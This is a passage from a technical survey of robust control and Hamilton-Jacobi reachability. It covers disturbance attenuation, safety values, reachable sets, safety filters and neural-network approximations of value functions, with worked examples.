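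When a is negative, achieving the optimal attenuation level raises the average cost much less. With a = −1 and k = 1, the best rule for white noise is u = −0.41x, which has a gain of 0.765 and an average cost of 0.41. The rule u = −x achieves γ\* = 0.707 with an average cost of 0.5. A designer concerned about sustained disturbances might reasonably accept that increase.

Even then, the solution becomes sensitive to γ near γ\*. In this example, the Riccati equation gives p = 1 at the optimum but p = 0.83 when γ is 1 per cent higher, and it has no real solution for any γ below the optimum. At γ\*, the worst disturbance exactly cancels the state's tendency to return to zero. Xiang and Shi require a gain strictly below γ, so they assume γ > γ\* throughout.

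Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, compare the H-infinity controller for discrete-time linear systems with an ideal controller that knows the whole disturbance in advance. They call the difference in cost the regret. If Δ is the distance between the actual disturbance and the worst one, they prove that the regret is at most c₁Δ + c₂Δ², where the constants depend on the system. The regret is therefore zero when the worst disturbance occurs, and the bound grows with Δ. A controller that relies on an inaccurate forecast of the disturbance has a smaller regret bound when its forecast error equals Δ. Comparing upper bounds does not prove that the H-infinity controller always has the higher cost, and the comparison assumes that the designer has a forecast whose error is no larger than Δ.

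## From the value to a bound on deviation

A limit on total output energy does not by itself keep a drone from hitting a wall. An offset of 1 for 2 time units and an offset of 10 for 0.02 time units both give an output energy of 2. The attenuation certificate also limits the offset at each moment, but only loosely, and only for disturbances that die out. If a disturbance persists, the designer needs a bound on its strength at each instant. To ensure that the drone never crosses a given line, the designer needs a game with a different payoff.

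### What the certificate implies about the state

In the earlier example, x' = x + u + d with output y = x and γ² = 2, we have V = ½ · 4.449x² and u = −4.449x. The certificate limits the combined energy of the output and control to γ² times the disturbance energy plus 2V(x(0)). With no disturbance and x(0) = 1, the limit is 4.45 and the actual combined energy is 3.01. Van der Schaft points out that if the disturbance has finite total energy, so do the output and the control, for any initial state.

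This limit leaves out the final term V(x(T)). We can keep that term and drop the output and control instead:

V(x(T)) ≤ V(x(0)) + ½γ² ∫ |d|² dt.

Now the left side limits the state, provided that V grows in every direction. The inequality does not limit a component of the state that does not affect V. If the state starts at 0 and the disturbance energy is 1, the inequality becomes ½ · 4.449 x(T)² ≤ 1, so |x(T)| ≤ 0.67.

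The true worst case is 0.38. Under this feedback x' = −3.449x + d, so the effect of a push at time s is multiplied by e^(−3.449(T − s)) by the end of the flight. Adding up these effects and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives |x(T)| ≤ 1/√6.899 = 0.38. The push that achieves this starts weak, because the effects of early pushes mostly fade, and grows exponentially to a strength of 2.63 at time T.

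The tank from the previous section explains the slack. A disturbance of energy 1 can add at most ½γ² = 1 to the tank, but the one that maximizes the deviation leaves only 0.32 there at time T. The output and control drain 0.22. The other 0.46 never enters, because only the disturbance d = V_x/γ² = 2.22x fills the tank at the full rate. The disturbance that maximizes the deviation is d = 6.90x, about three times as strong.

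A designer can tighten the bound without changing the controller. For this feedback rule, ½px² is a storage function for every p between 4.449 and 9.348. The HJI equation gives the smallest p, and therefore the weakest bound on the state. With p = 9.348, the bound falls to 0.46. If we drop the output and control terms from the storage inequality, p can rise to 13.8, and the bound is then exactly 0.38. So the best function for designing the controller need not be the best for bounding the state.

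### Disturbances that do not die out

Suppose a light, steady wind gives d = 0.1 for the whole flight. The state settles at 0.1/3.449 = 0.029. But the disturbance energy is 0.01T, so the certificate gives only |x(T)| ≤ 0.067√T, a bound of 0.67 after 100 time units and 6.7 after 10,000.

Removing the slack hardly helps, since the exact worst case for the same energy also grows, to 3.8 after 10,000 time units. An energy bound has to allow for a disturbance that concentrates all its energy at the end. Such a disturbance could push the state to 3.8, but its strength would reach 26 instead of 0.1.

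The energy inequality still limits averages. Dividing it by T shows that, over a long flight, the root-mean-square size of the output and control together is at most γ times that of the disturbance, or 0.141 here. This bound would be enough for estimating fuel use, but it allows an occasional large excursion.

If the designer knows that |d| never exceeds 0.1, the same calculation with this limit applied at each instant gives |x(T)| ≤ 0.1/3.449 = 0.029 for every T. A constant disturbance of 0.1 brings the state close to this bound as T grows. The calculation requires knowing the limit on the disturbance. In *Nonlinear almost disturbance decoupling*, Marino, Respondek and colleagues (1994) construct feedback rules that make the energy gain from disturbance to output as small as desired in certain nonlinear systems. Unlike their earlier peak-based rules, these need no known bound on the disturbance's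 size, which they count as an advantage. They note that nearly all reasonable ways of posing this problem lead to the same conditions for linear systems but not for nonlinear ones, so a designer cannot assume that protecting the output from a disturbance's energy also protects it from the disturbance's peaks.

### Signal budgets and stage bounds

The question of how far bounded disturbances can move a system is older than differential games. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A*, trace it to Bulgakov, who asked in the 1940s how large a system's final deviation can be when its input is bounded at each instant. Soviet researchers studied the problem widely, but most Western researchers ignored it or had never heard of it.

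Bulgakov's problem has no controller, so it is a maximisation over disturbances rather than a game. For a weight on a lightly damped spring, p'' = −p − 0.2p' + d with |d| ≤ 0.1, a steady push of 0.1 eventually holds the weight at p = 0.1. A push of the same strength that reverses direction in time with the oscillation can drive it to 0.64. Testing only steady pushes would therefore underestimate the worst-case deviation by a factor of about six.

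Adding a controller turns the problem into a game, which Gadzhiev and Stikhin studied in the early 1960s. Gadzhiev limited the disturbance's total energy (a signal budget), while Stikhin limited the disturbance at each time step (a stage bound). Progress then stalled, partly because the min-max and max-min differ in the cases of interest, even for linear systems.

Mannini and Rawlings solve the signal-budget game for linear systems in discrete time, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Gw, where x⁺ is the next state and w is the disturbance. The objective is quadratic in state and control, and the sum of |w|² over the flight is at most α. The adversary can't act once its budget is used up, so Bellman's recursion has to treat the remaining budget b as an extra state, which makes V(x, b) hard to compute on a grid. They instead penalise the disturbance's energy with a weight λ, much as γ² does in the attenuation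 game. For a fixed λ, a Riccati recursion solves the problem in x alone. At every step, the controller finds the right λ for the current state and budget by minimising a convex function of one variable.

Inside an ellipsoid around the origin, whose width grows with √α, the optimal disturbance penalty does not depend on the starting state. The optimal first control there is linear in that state and coincides with the standard H-infinity rule. Outside the ellipsoid, the penalty depends on the starting state, so the control rule is nonlinear.

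Far from the origin, the starting offset accounts for most of the cost, and a limited disturbance cannot add much to it. The best rule therefore moves towards the rule for no disturbance, and reaches it when the budget is zero. One example is x⁺ = x + u + w, with weights of 0.2 on x² and 1 on u². Over a long horizon, the H-infinity rule is u = −x, while the rule for no disturbance is about u = −0.36x. After a large change of target, a controller that kept to u = −x would start with an input nearly three times as large as the no-disturbance rule's, to guard against a comparatively small disturbance. Earlier H-infinity work mostly assumed a start at rest, where this effect does not appear, whereas the new solution holds for arbitrary initial states.

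Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II*, treat the stage bound |w_k|² ≤ α_k, where k numbers the time steps. Unused disturbance energy doesn't carry over between steps, so the state no longer needs to include the remaining budget, but each step needs its own Lagrange multiplier. They divide the cost by the total energy the bounds allow, because a disturbance of bounded size can still inject unlimited energy over an infinite horizon. When the bound was the same at every step, their computed solutions stayed close to the H-infinity solution for most of a long horizon. This suggests that a controller designed for an energy budget is also nearly optimal for a constant stage bound, although they leave open the general conditions under which this happens.

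They prefer stage bounds for practical work because real disturbances are not planned allocations of a fixed total. That argument is not very strong, since the worst disturbance under a stage bound can also need careful timing, as it does with the spring. A better reason is that disturbances such as wind have no fixed total. Both papers use a sum of squares as the cost, so even the stage-bound solution limits an average rather than the largest deviation.

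### The safety value

To limit the largest deviation directly, let g(x) measure the danger at state x, for example the distance |x| from the target. The cost of a flight is the largest value of g between the present time t and the final time T. The safety value V(t, x) is the lowest cost the controller can guarantee. There is no running cost, and g counts at every moment instead of only at the end.

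The derivation follows the one for accumulated cost. Over a short step h, the worst moment of the flight is either now or later, so

V(t, x) ≈ max{g(x), min over u, max over d of V(t + h, x + h f(x, u, d))}.

Expanding the last term to first order and subtracting V(t, x) from both sides gives

0 ≈ max{g − V, h (V_t + min over u, max over d of V_x · f)}.

Since h is positive, dividing the second entry by h does not change whether it is positive, zero or negative. In the limit,

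max{g − V, V_t + min over u, max over d of V_x · f} = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x).

At each state at least one of the two entries is zero. If V = g, the present moment is as bad as anything the adversary can force later. If V is larger than g, the worst moment lies ahead, and V obeys the ordinary HJI equation until then. As before, V may have kinks, where the equation holds in the viscosity sense. Papers on safety usually measure a margin that is large when the system is safe, so their controller maximises its minimum and their equation has a min where this one has a max.

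The game x' = u + d with |u| ≤ α and |d| ≤ β shows how much the payoff matters. Let α = 1, β = 0.6, T = 2 and x = 0.8. The best guaranteed final distance from zero is 0, because the controller has just enough time to bring the state back to zero. The safety value is 0.8, because the state starts that far from zero. If the adversary is stronger (β > α), the distance keeps growing under best play, and the two values are equal.

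### Reachable sets

If a drone must keep g below a limit c, the controller can succeed from any starting state with V < c, whatever the disturbance does. From states with V ≥ c, the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe region within the time left. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, call these states the backward reachable set.

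Suppose there is a wall at p = 1, and the drone has p' = v and v' = u + d, again with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.6. Let g = p. A drone that is moving towards the wall can count on a net braking force of 0.4, so it needs a distance of v²/0.8 to stop. If there is enough time left for it to stop, the safety value is

V = p + v²/0.8 when v > 0, and V = p otherwise.

At p = 0 and v = 1, V = 1.25. The drone is one unit from the wall, but it can't avoid a collision under the worst wind. At v = 0.8, V is 0.8 and the drone is safe. Without wind, the drone would need a distance of only 0.5 to stop from v = 1.

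To prove that the equation finds this set, Mitchell and colleagues turn the problem into a game about the final state. On its own, such a game would miss a drone that flies into the unsafe region and out again before time T. They therefore let the adversary multiply the dynamics by a number between 0 and 1, so that it can freeze the motion at the worst moment. A frozen path visits only states that the original path would have visited, so the extra power creates no new danger. Multiplying f by that number and maximising over it replaces a negative Hamiltonian with zero, which gives

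V_t + max{0, min over u, max over d of V_x · f} = 0.

This equation has the same solution as the one with g − V. In *Linear Supervision for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional Neural Control and Differential Games*, Sharpless, Feng and colleagues (2024) use the corresponding equation, with a minimum in place of the maximum, for a controller meant to reach a target.

Isaacs's capture time jumps at barriers, but the safety value V is continuous if f and g are bounded and Lipschitz. V also has a useful gradient outside the reachable set, where the capture time is infinite and has none. Because V is continuous, a grid can locate the boundary of the reachable set to within a fraction of a cell. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on a game between two aircraft with three relative coordinates, for which an exact solution exists. The average error was under 3 per cent of a grid cell, and the largest was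 about one cell.

They then applied the method to about 1,600 cases from the Oakland air traffic control centre, where the unsafe region was a separation of less than five nautical miles. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, a good result for a model in which aircraft fly at constant speed in two dimensions. However, the numerical error can have either sign, so the computed set may leave out a few unsafe states.

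Some tasks require reaching a target while avoiding a danger, such as landing on a platform without touching the mast beside it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* defines the reach-avoid set as the states from which the system can reach the target while satisfying its constraints throughout. The payoff for a given landing time is the larger of the distance to the target at that time and the worst danger up to then, and the controller minimizes this payoff over landing times. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, formulate such problems for nonlinear dynamics without the discontinuous Hamiltonians of some earlier approaches.

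### Discounting without a final time

Many systems have no natural final time. In discrete time, the safety value of an endless flight satisfies

V(x) = max{g(x), min over u, max over d of V(x⁺)}.

Many other functions also solve the equation. For example, if g is never above 1, then V = 1 everywhere and V = 5 everywhere are both solutions. An algorithm that starts with an estimate that is too high may therefore never correct it.

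Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, normally deals with endless problems by giving future rewards less weight. But it adds rewards up, and Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, point to this cumulative objective as an obstacle when the task is to reach a goal and avoid failure. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discount that suits a worst-moment payoff. With a disturbance included and ρ between 0 and 1, it reads

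V(x) = (1 − ρ) g(x) + ρ max{g(x), min over u, max over d of V(x⁺)}.

One can read 1 − ρ as the chance that the flight ends at the current step, with the current danger as its cost. The constant 5 no longer solves the equation. Each update now multiplies the largest error in V by at most ρ, so there is only one bounded solution and repeated updates converge to it.

The discounted value is never larger than the true one, so it can understate a distant danger. Suppose g is −1 while a drone flies safely and 1 once it has crashed, and a crash is unavoidable in 100 steps. The true value is 1. With ρ = 0.99, the discounted value is −1 + 2 · 0.99¹⁰⁰ = −0.27, and a designer who treats negative values as safe would accept this state. With ρ = 0.999, the value is 0.81, which correctly classifies the state as unsafe, but errors take ten times as many updates to shrink by the same factor. A common compromise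 is to raise ρ towards 1 as training proceeds.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* uses a final time instead of a discount. Its recursion works backwards from the known final values V = g, which rule out a wrong constant.

### Safety filters

A designer may want a drone to film a race or learn a new manoeuvre as well as stay safe. A safety filter lets any controller fly the drone while V is well below the limit, and overrides it when V gets close. The override is the control that minimises the largest value of V_x · f over the disturbances. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues) proposes a framework of this kind that works with any learning algorithm, because the safety argument does not depend on what the algorithm has learned.

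For the drone approaching the wall at v = 0.5, the filter must apply full braking once p = 0.6875, where V reaches 1. Against the worst wind, the drone then stops exactly at the wall. A real controller checks the state only at intervals. If it checks every 0.05 time units, the other controller and the wind could raise V by about 0.135 between checks, so the filter must start braking when V is about 0.86.

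A filter that switches between no intervention and full braking can make the motion jerky. A smoother filter caps how fast V may rise and lowers the cap as V nears its limit. For the drone, V rises at a rate of at most 2.5v(1 + u), regardless of the wind. If the filter keeps this bound at or below 4(1 − V), then at v = 0.5 it allows any thrust at p = 0, requires u ≤ −0.4 at p = 0.5, and requires full braking at V = 1. Engineers call a function used this way a control barrier function.

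The gradient-free method provides some evidence that filters also work with an approximate value. Its developers trained a neural network to estimate V for a small race car and added a filter of the smoother kind to a deliberately weak controller. In 50 simulated trials of 40 seconds, the filtered car had no collisions on the training tracks or on new tracks. Without the filter, 56 per cent of trials on the training tracks and 48 per cent on the new tracks ended in a collision. A physical radio-controlled car with the filter completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track at up to 1.5 metres per second without a collision, while the unfiltered controller hit something three times in its first lap.

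Part of that difference arises because the unfiltered controllers were so bad. The one on the physical car followed the racing line at maximum speed regardless of the consequences. A filter would help a competent driver less. The worst-case argument also requires the estimated V to be at least as large as the true V near the track's edge, and ten clean laps cannot establish that.

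## Approximating the value with a neural network

The race car's safety filter relied on a neural network's approximation of the value. Such an approximation can be wrong even when the designer knows the dynamics f exactly. We assume for now that f is known, so all errors come from the approximation.

### Why grids stop at about five state variables

A conventional solver stores V at the points of a grid. The table below assumes 100 points along each axis, four bytes per stored number and a computer that updates a billion points per second.

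| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one time step | Time for one backward step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes | 0.001 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes | 32 million years |

Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Even two drones flying in three dimensions have twelve state variables, three positions and three velocities each. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) put the practical limit of grid methods at five. Attempts with seven used grids so coarse that numerical errors built up quickly.

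One alternative is to write V as a polynomial and solve for its coefficients. *Robust feedback control of nonlinear PDEs by numerical approximation* (Kalise, Kundu and Kunisch, 2019) does this for the HJI equation of the attenuation game with up to about twelve state variables. The method needs integrals over the whole state space. These are practical to compute only if the dynamics are sums of products of one-variable functions, and a force that depends on the distance between two drones does not have this form.

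A neural network does not need this structure. A network with eight layers of 512 units has about two million weights, which take up 8 megabytes whether the state has three variables or twelve. The difficulty is finding weights that make the network's output close to V.

### Training on the equation itself

DeepReach represents the safety value by a network V_θ(t, x), where θ stands for the weights. Nobody has to supply correct values for training, because a computer can differentiate the network exactly and check how badly it violates the HJI equation at any point. With the signs used here, the loss at a randomly sampled time and state is

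|V_θ − g| (only for samples at the final time) + λ |max{g − V_θ, ∂V_θ/∂t + min over u, max over d of ∂V_θ/∂x · f}|.

The first term compares the network with the danger g, which is the correct value at the final time. Without this term, a large constant would be a perfect solution. The second term is the size of the residual, and λ sets its weight relative to the first.

If x' = u + d with |u| ≤ 1, |d| ≤ 1.5 and g = |x|, and the network starts as V_θ = |x| at every time, then the first term is zero. At x = 0.4, the residual is max{0, 0 + 0.5} = 0.5, because the adversary can increase |x| at a rate of 0.5 and the initial V_θ does not include this growth. Training therefore raises V_θ at earlier times until V_θ decreases in time at a rate of 0.5, like the true value |x| + 0.5(T − t).

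Each evaluation of the residual requires a minimum over u and a maximum over d. If the dynamics are affine in both inputs, both have closed forms. In Bansal and Tomlin's first example, the two-aircraft game that Mitchell and colleagues also used, each player turns hard left or hard right, depending on the sign of a known combination of the gradient's entries. Without closed forms, training would require solving a small optimisation problem at every sample.

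The loss contains derivatives of the network, so the activation function matters. The common ReLU function returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, which makes the network's gradient piecewise constant, with jumps between pieces. DeepReach instead uses sine functions, whose derivatives are just as smooth as the functions themselves. According to *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023), sine networks had a mean squared error a tenth that of the alternatives in earlier experiments, and a ReLU network failed to learn the value of a three-state system at all. Bansal and Tomlin applied DeepReach to a nine-state collision problem with several vehicles and a ten-state problem with a narrow passage.

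### Getting the final cost back to the start

The residual compares the network only with itself at neighbouring times and states. The correct value is known only at the final time, so training has to carry it back to the start of the flight through a long chain of these comparisons. Suppose that in the scalar game with T = 2, the network is 0.3 too low at t = 1. It can satisfy the equation at every earlier time and still be 0.3 too low, because adding a constant changes neither V_t nor V_x. Training the early times before the later ones are right is therefore largely wasted.

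Bansal and Tomlin first train the network only at the final time, then sample times from a window that slowly extends backwards. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a later variant that writes the network as V_θ = g + (T − t)N_θ. The second term is zero at the final time, so the network always has the correct value there and the first term of the loss is unnecessary.

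*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* divides the time horizon into windows and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last. After training a network, the method freezes it and uses its values as the final cost for the window before. Any error in a frozen network would pass to the networks for all earlier windows, so the method corrects each network against simulated flights before freezing it.

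In one test, two cars approach each other on a road partly blocked by a stranded vehicle, and one has to give way early in an eight-second horizon. The problem has ten state variables and no adversary. The trained controller brought both cars to their goals in 99.7 per cent of trials, compared with 65.6 per cent without the correction step and 9.3 per cent with a single network for the whole horizon.

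### Small residuals and wrong values

A function can have a low average residual and still give the wrong value. The false solution W satisfies its equation everywhere except at a corner, which a smooth network can round. If we replace |x| in W by √(x² + 0.0001), the average residual for x between −1 and 1 is 0.004 at every time, and fewer than one random sample in a hundred would fall where the residual is above 0.2. But at x = 0 and t = 0 the function is −0.79, while the true value is 0.

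*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) adapts a convergence analysis developed for other neural solvers to DeepReach. The analysis is of limited practical help because, as Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR*, such networks recover the exact value only in the limit where the residual vanishes over the whole domain, which trained networks never reach.

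Simulated flights provide a check that does not depend on the residual. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) adds them to DeepReach's training. Model predictive control searches for a good plan by simulating candidate control sequences from a sampled state. The network is then trained to match the value at the worst moment of the resulting flight, as well as to reduce the residual. This would show that W is wrong, because no simulated flight can end at a negative distance.

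Without a disturbance, the target is never below the true value, because no plan can do better than the best one. This guarantee no longer holds when there is an adversary. MADR, described by Givens and colleagues, extends the method to games and chooses the simulated disturbance from the network's current gradient. If the gradient is wrong, the simulated adversary may be too weak and the target too low. MADR regenerates its targets as the network improves, and it adds a penalty when the network classifies a state as safe but the simulated flight from that state failed.

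Sharpless and colleagues take their extra targets from linear models. The value of a linear game can often be computed at a single state without a grid, as with the formula for the hovering drone. They combine these values with the residual of the full nonlinear equation, and report better speed and accuracy on a game with 50 state variables and a quadrotor with ten. The linear values are less accurate where the nonlinear terms are large, so the residual has to correct them there.

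Errors in a safety value are also more dangerous in one direction than the other. DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, but a positive residual can push the learned value below the true value, so the network classifies an unsafe state as safe. A negative residual only makes the classification more conservative. ConDR, which appeared in November 2026, therefore trains the network towards a residual of −ε instead of zero. This uses the same one-sided inequality as the first half of the verification theorem.

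ConDR writes the network as g plus (T − t) times a positive quantity, so V_θ never falls below the present danger, g. The main term of its loss penalises residuals above −ε. On its own, this term would allow the network to classify every state as unsafe, so another term pushes the residual towards −ε, except where V_θ is already close to g. The exact solution of the shifted equation exceeds the true value by at most ε(T − t), which is 0.05 when ε = 0.05 and one time unit is left, but the trained network only approximates that solution.

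Givens and colleagues compared ConDR with DeepReach and MADR on four systems with three to thirteen state variables. ConDR misclassified the smallest share of unsafe states and led to the fewest collisions, while its safety filter intervened only slightly more often. At equal rates of missed unsafe states, ConDR's unsafe sets were also the smallest, which suggests that its advantage didn't come simply from marking more states as unsafe.

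### Freezing the strategies

For bounded inputs, the closed forms of the minimum and maximum contain absolute values of the gradient's entries. These put kinks in the loss, which complicate training. Yang and colleagues avoid the kinks with policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. In the evaluation step, they fix both players' feedback rules and train a network to satisfy the equation for those rules. This equation has no minimum or maximum, so it is linear in V. In the improvement step, they compute new rules at each state from the network's gradient.

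We can carry out the method by hand for x' = x + u + d with y = x and γ² = 2, where the exact solution is V = ½ · 4.449x². Fix the rules u = −kx and d = lx. With V = ½px², the evaluation step gives

p = (1 + k² − 2l²) / (2(k − 1 − l)),

and the improvement step sets k = p and l = p/2. Starting from k = 5 and no disturbance, p takes the values 3.25, 5.03, 4.50 and 4.45. The first value is too low because the fixed adversary did nothing, so stopping there would understate the worst-case cost.

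Yang and colleagues prove that when a neural network approximates the value, the error after n rounds is at most C(r + ρⁿ). Here r measures the largest residual left by any evaluation step, C is a constant, and ρ is about 0.71 (ρ is not a discount factor here). Both the error and r are root-mean-square measures over the whole state space, so they can be small even when the error in a small region is large. The proof also requires random noise in every direction. As the noise variance λ shrinks, C grows like e^(cT/λ), where c is another constant, and the bound becomes useless. Most of the games discussed so far have no noise, so the theorem does not cover them.

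### Accurate values with inaccurate gradients

A network can be very close to V everywhere and still make the controller push the wrong way, as the ripple 0.01 sin(1000x) showed. Trained networks do develop ripples, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* reports severe ones in a sine network trained to learn the safety value of a quadrotor flying through a gate, where the danger function has sharp edges.

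*Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (Qi, 2025) proposes guarding against such errors by letting the adversary alter the gradient too. At each state, the adversary may add to V_x any vector δ of length at most ε. The most harmful δ points in the direction of motion and adds ε|f| to the Hamiltonian. This term penalizes the controller by ε for every unit of distance the state travels. Qi's full equation also includes random noise and a disturbance that acts through the noise.

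The simplest test of this idea is x' = u with running cost x² + u² and no final time. Without the charge, V = x² and the best rule is u = −x. Adding the charge raises the value to V = x² + ε|x| but doesn't change the best rule, because the state has to travel the distance |x| to reach zero anyway.

Qi's scalar example discounts future costs, which makes it worthwhile to put off moving, so the best rule should push slightly less hard. Qi finds that it pushes harder, but Qi's formula for the correction leaves out the effect of u on the charge. Including that effect reverses the sign of the correction, except very close to zero.

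Letting the adversary choose any slope within ε of the approximate one also cannot correct a gradient with the wrong sign. In the ripple example, with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 1.5, the approximate slope at x = 0.4 is about −4.3, while the true slope is 1. Setting ε = 10 lets the adversary choose any slope between −14.3 and 5.7, which includes the true one, but the control with the best worst case over this range still pushes away from the target at 64 per cent of full thrust.

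Qi also added the penalty on motion to a reinforcement-learning algorithm that had to balance a simulated pendulum. Over ten runs, training was much more stable with the penalty than without it. The penalty might have helped by discouraging the controller from exploiting errors in the gradient, or by directly rewarding it for keeping the pendulum still, which is the goal of the task. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. When Qi added noise to the actions, average performance fell somewhat faster with the penalty, but results varied much less between runs.

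The gradient-free method seems more promising. For each input, it compares V at the next states reached under that input's two extremes. A system with 79 controls needs 158 evaluations of V, while trying every combination of extremes would need about 6 × 10²³. Choosing each input separately relies on dynamics that are affine in u and d, because otherwise the best value of one input could depend on the others. A second network then learns to imitate these choices, with less weight on those where the two values of V were nearly equal. Since no step uses the gradient of V, the method can use ordinary ReLU networks.

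The success rate still depends on the time step. In the test with two cars, steps between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds gave success rates of at least 93 per cent. The rate fell to 79 per cent with a step of 0.3 seconds, because the simulated motion became too crude, and to 82 per cent with a step of 0.025 seconds, probably because small errors in the network can reverse the comparison over such short steps, as the ripple could.

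### How accurate are the trained networks?

Measuring a network's error requires a reference solution, which grid methods cannot compute in high dimensions. The largest tests therefore use games that split into small ones. In the publisher-subscriber system, one agent influences many followers that do not affect each other, so the game's value is a sum of low-dimensional values. The results below are for the start of the horizon. "Direct training" means minimising the residual of the HJI equation without fixing the strategies.

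| Method | State variables | Adversary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training (Yang and colleagues) | 3, 5, 11 | Yes | 1.4%, 1.7%, 6.3% (relative) |
| Policy iteration (Yang and colleagues) | 3, 5, 11 | Yes | 1.1%, 1.6%, 4.8% (relative) |
| DeepReach with simulated flights (Feng and colleagues) | 40, 80 | No | 0.007, 0.026 (mean squared) |
| Gradient-free method | 40, 80 | No | 0.006, 0.023 (mean squared) |

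Policy iteration has a lower error at the start than direct training for all three problem sizes. The two methods took almost the same time to train, about 23 hours for eleven variables. The advantage is less consistent than Yang and colleagues suggest, because with eleven variables direct training had the lower average error at three of the five times they checked before the end. In a two-variable problem where a robot avoids a moving obstacle, policy iteration came within about 0.1 per cent of a grid solution.

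The results for 40 and 80 variables show that a network can represent a value in far more dimensions than any grid can handle. They provide little evidence about games, though, because they involve no adversary. A value that splits into small pieces may also be easier to learn than one in which every variable interacts with every other.

The gradient-free method was also tested on two real games. In one, with four state variables, a car has to avoid a person who tries to cause a collision. Out of 20,000 simulated starts, the network classified 206 as safe that ended in a collision, compared with 1,569 for a grid solver. The grid solution had visible numerical errors, so even a grid is not always a reliable reference. But each simulation used strategies derived from the value being tested, so a method that learns a weak adversary would look safer than it is.

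The other game has ten state variables and involves two pursuers chasing an evader around an obstacle. No reference solution exists, so the developers tested the learned strategies against a standard planner that samples many possible paths. Against the planner's evader, the learned pursuers succeeded in 88 per cent of trials and the planner's pursuers in 36 per cent. Some of the difference is probably because the learned pursuers had been trained to act together, while the planner controlled each pursuer separately.

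## When an approximate value is a guarantee

A trained network almost never equals the value function, but a designer can still prove guarantees about the controller it produces. The proof depends on the largest residual over all times and states, which can be large even when the training loss is low.

### The largest residual bounds the cost

Let U(t, x) be a smooth candidate for the value function, such as a network with sine activations. Suppose that U(T, x) ≥ g(x) at every state, and that the residual

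R = U_t + min over u, max over d of [L(x, u, d) + U_x · f(x, u, d)]

is at most ε at every time and state. Let the controller always use the u that attains the outer minimum. Against any disturbance, the chain rule gives

dU/dt + L ≤ R ≤ ε.

Integrating from t to T and using U(T, x(T)) ≥ g(x(T)) gives

g(x(T)) + ∫ L ds ≤ U(t, x) + ε(T − t).

The left side is the total cost of the flight, so U's strategy guarantees a cost of at most U + ε(T − t). The proof does not use the true value V, and U need not be close to it. If U is below g by up to ε₁ at the final time, the bound rises by ε₁.

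Negative residuals don't weaken this guarantee, but a lower bound on them limits how pessimistic U can be. If R is at least −ε everywhere and U(T, x) ≤ g(x), the second half of the verification theorem shows that an adversary who sees u can force a cost of at least U − ε(T − t). So if R is between −ε and ε everywhere and U(T, x) = g(x), V is within ε(T − t) of U.

The argument also covers the safety value. In the form of the equation that lets the adversary freeze the motion, the residual is U_t + max{0, min over u, max over d of U_x · f}. If it never exceeds ε, U rises along a flight at a rate of at most ε. U_t is also at most ε, so g(x) can exceed U(s, x) by at most ε(T − s) at any time s. The two errors add up to at most ε(T − t), so the largest value of g during the flight is at most U(t, x) + ε(T − t).

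The false solution W = |x| − 0.4(2 − t) is a good test of the bound. Its smooth copies

W_η = √(x² + η²) − 0.4(2 − t)

have the residual 0.4(1 − |x|/√(x² + η²)). Averaged over x between −1 and 1, this is about 0.4η, which vanishes as η shrinks. At x = 0 it is 0.4 for every η. The guarantee at x = 0 and t = 0 is therefore η − 0.8 + 0.4 × 2, which tends to −0.8 + 0.8 = 0. That is the true value, even though the candidate is wrong by 0.8. No cleverer smoothing could remove the bad point, because a candidate equal to −0.8 there with a largest residual below 0.4 would guarantee a negative distance.

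One bad point loosens the bound everywhere else. At x = 1, W gives the correct value of 0.2, but the guarantee is 1.0. Random samples can also easily miss such a point.

### Proving that no bad point exists

A designer can cover the gaps between samples by bounding how fast the residual can change. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind by Robey and colleagues, who check a neural control barrier function at sampled points and use a Lipschitz bound to extend each check to a surrounding ball. For W_η with η = 0.01, the residual can change by 40 per unit of x. To know it to within 0.01, a designer would need a sample every 0.0005, or 4,000 samples between −1 and 1. With six state variables, the same spacing would require about 4 × 10²¹ samples.

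In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) use a solver that reasons about formulas instead of samples. They write the network and its derivatives as one formula, and the solver checks whether any time and state in a given region make the residual larger than ε₂ in absolute value. It also checks whether the network can miss the terminal cost by more than ε₁. If neither is possible, the network is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the true safety value.

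The proof compares the network with the exact solutions of two altered equations, which describe games with ε₂ added to or subtracted from the objective per unit of time. The values of these games bound both the network and the true value from above and below. A designer can then move the boundary of the computed reachable set outwards by the total error to get a set guaranteed to contain the true one, or inwards by the same amount to get a set guaranteed to lie inside it.

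The solver, dReal, accepts sines and exponentials, so it can handle both nonlinear dynamics and sine networks. No algorithm can decide every formula with these functions exactly, so dReal allows a small tolerance. It may report a violation that exists only within that tolerance, but a report of no violation is a proof that none exists.

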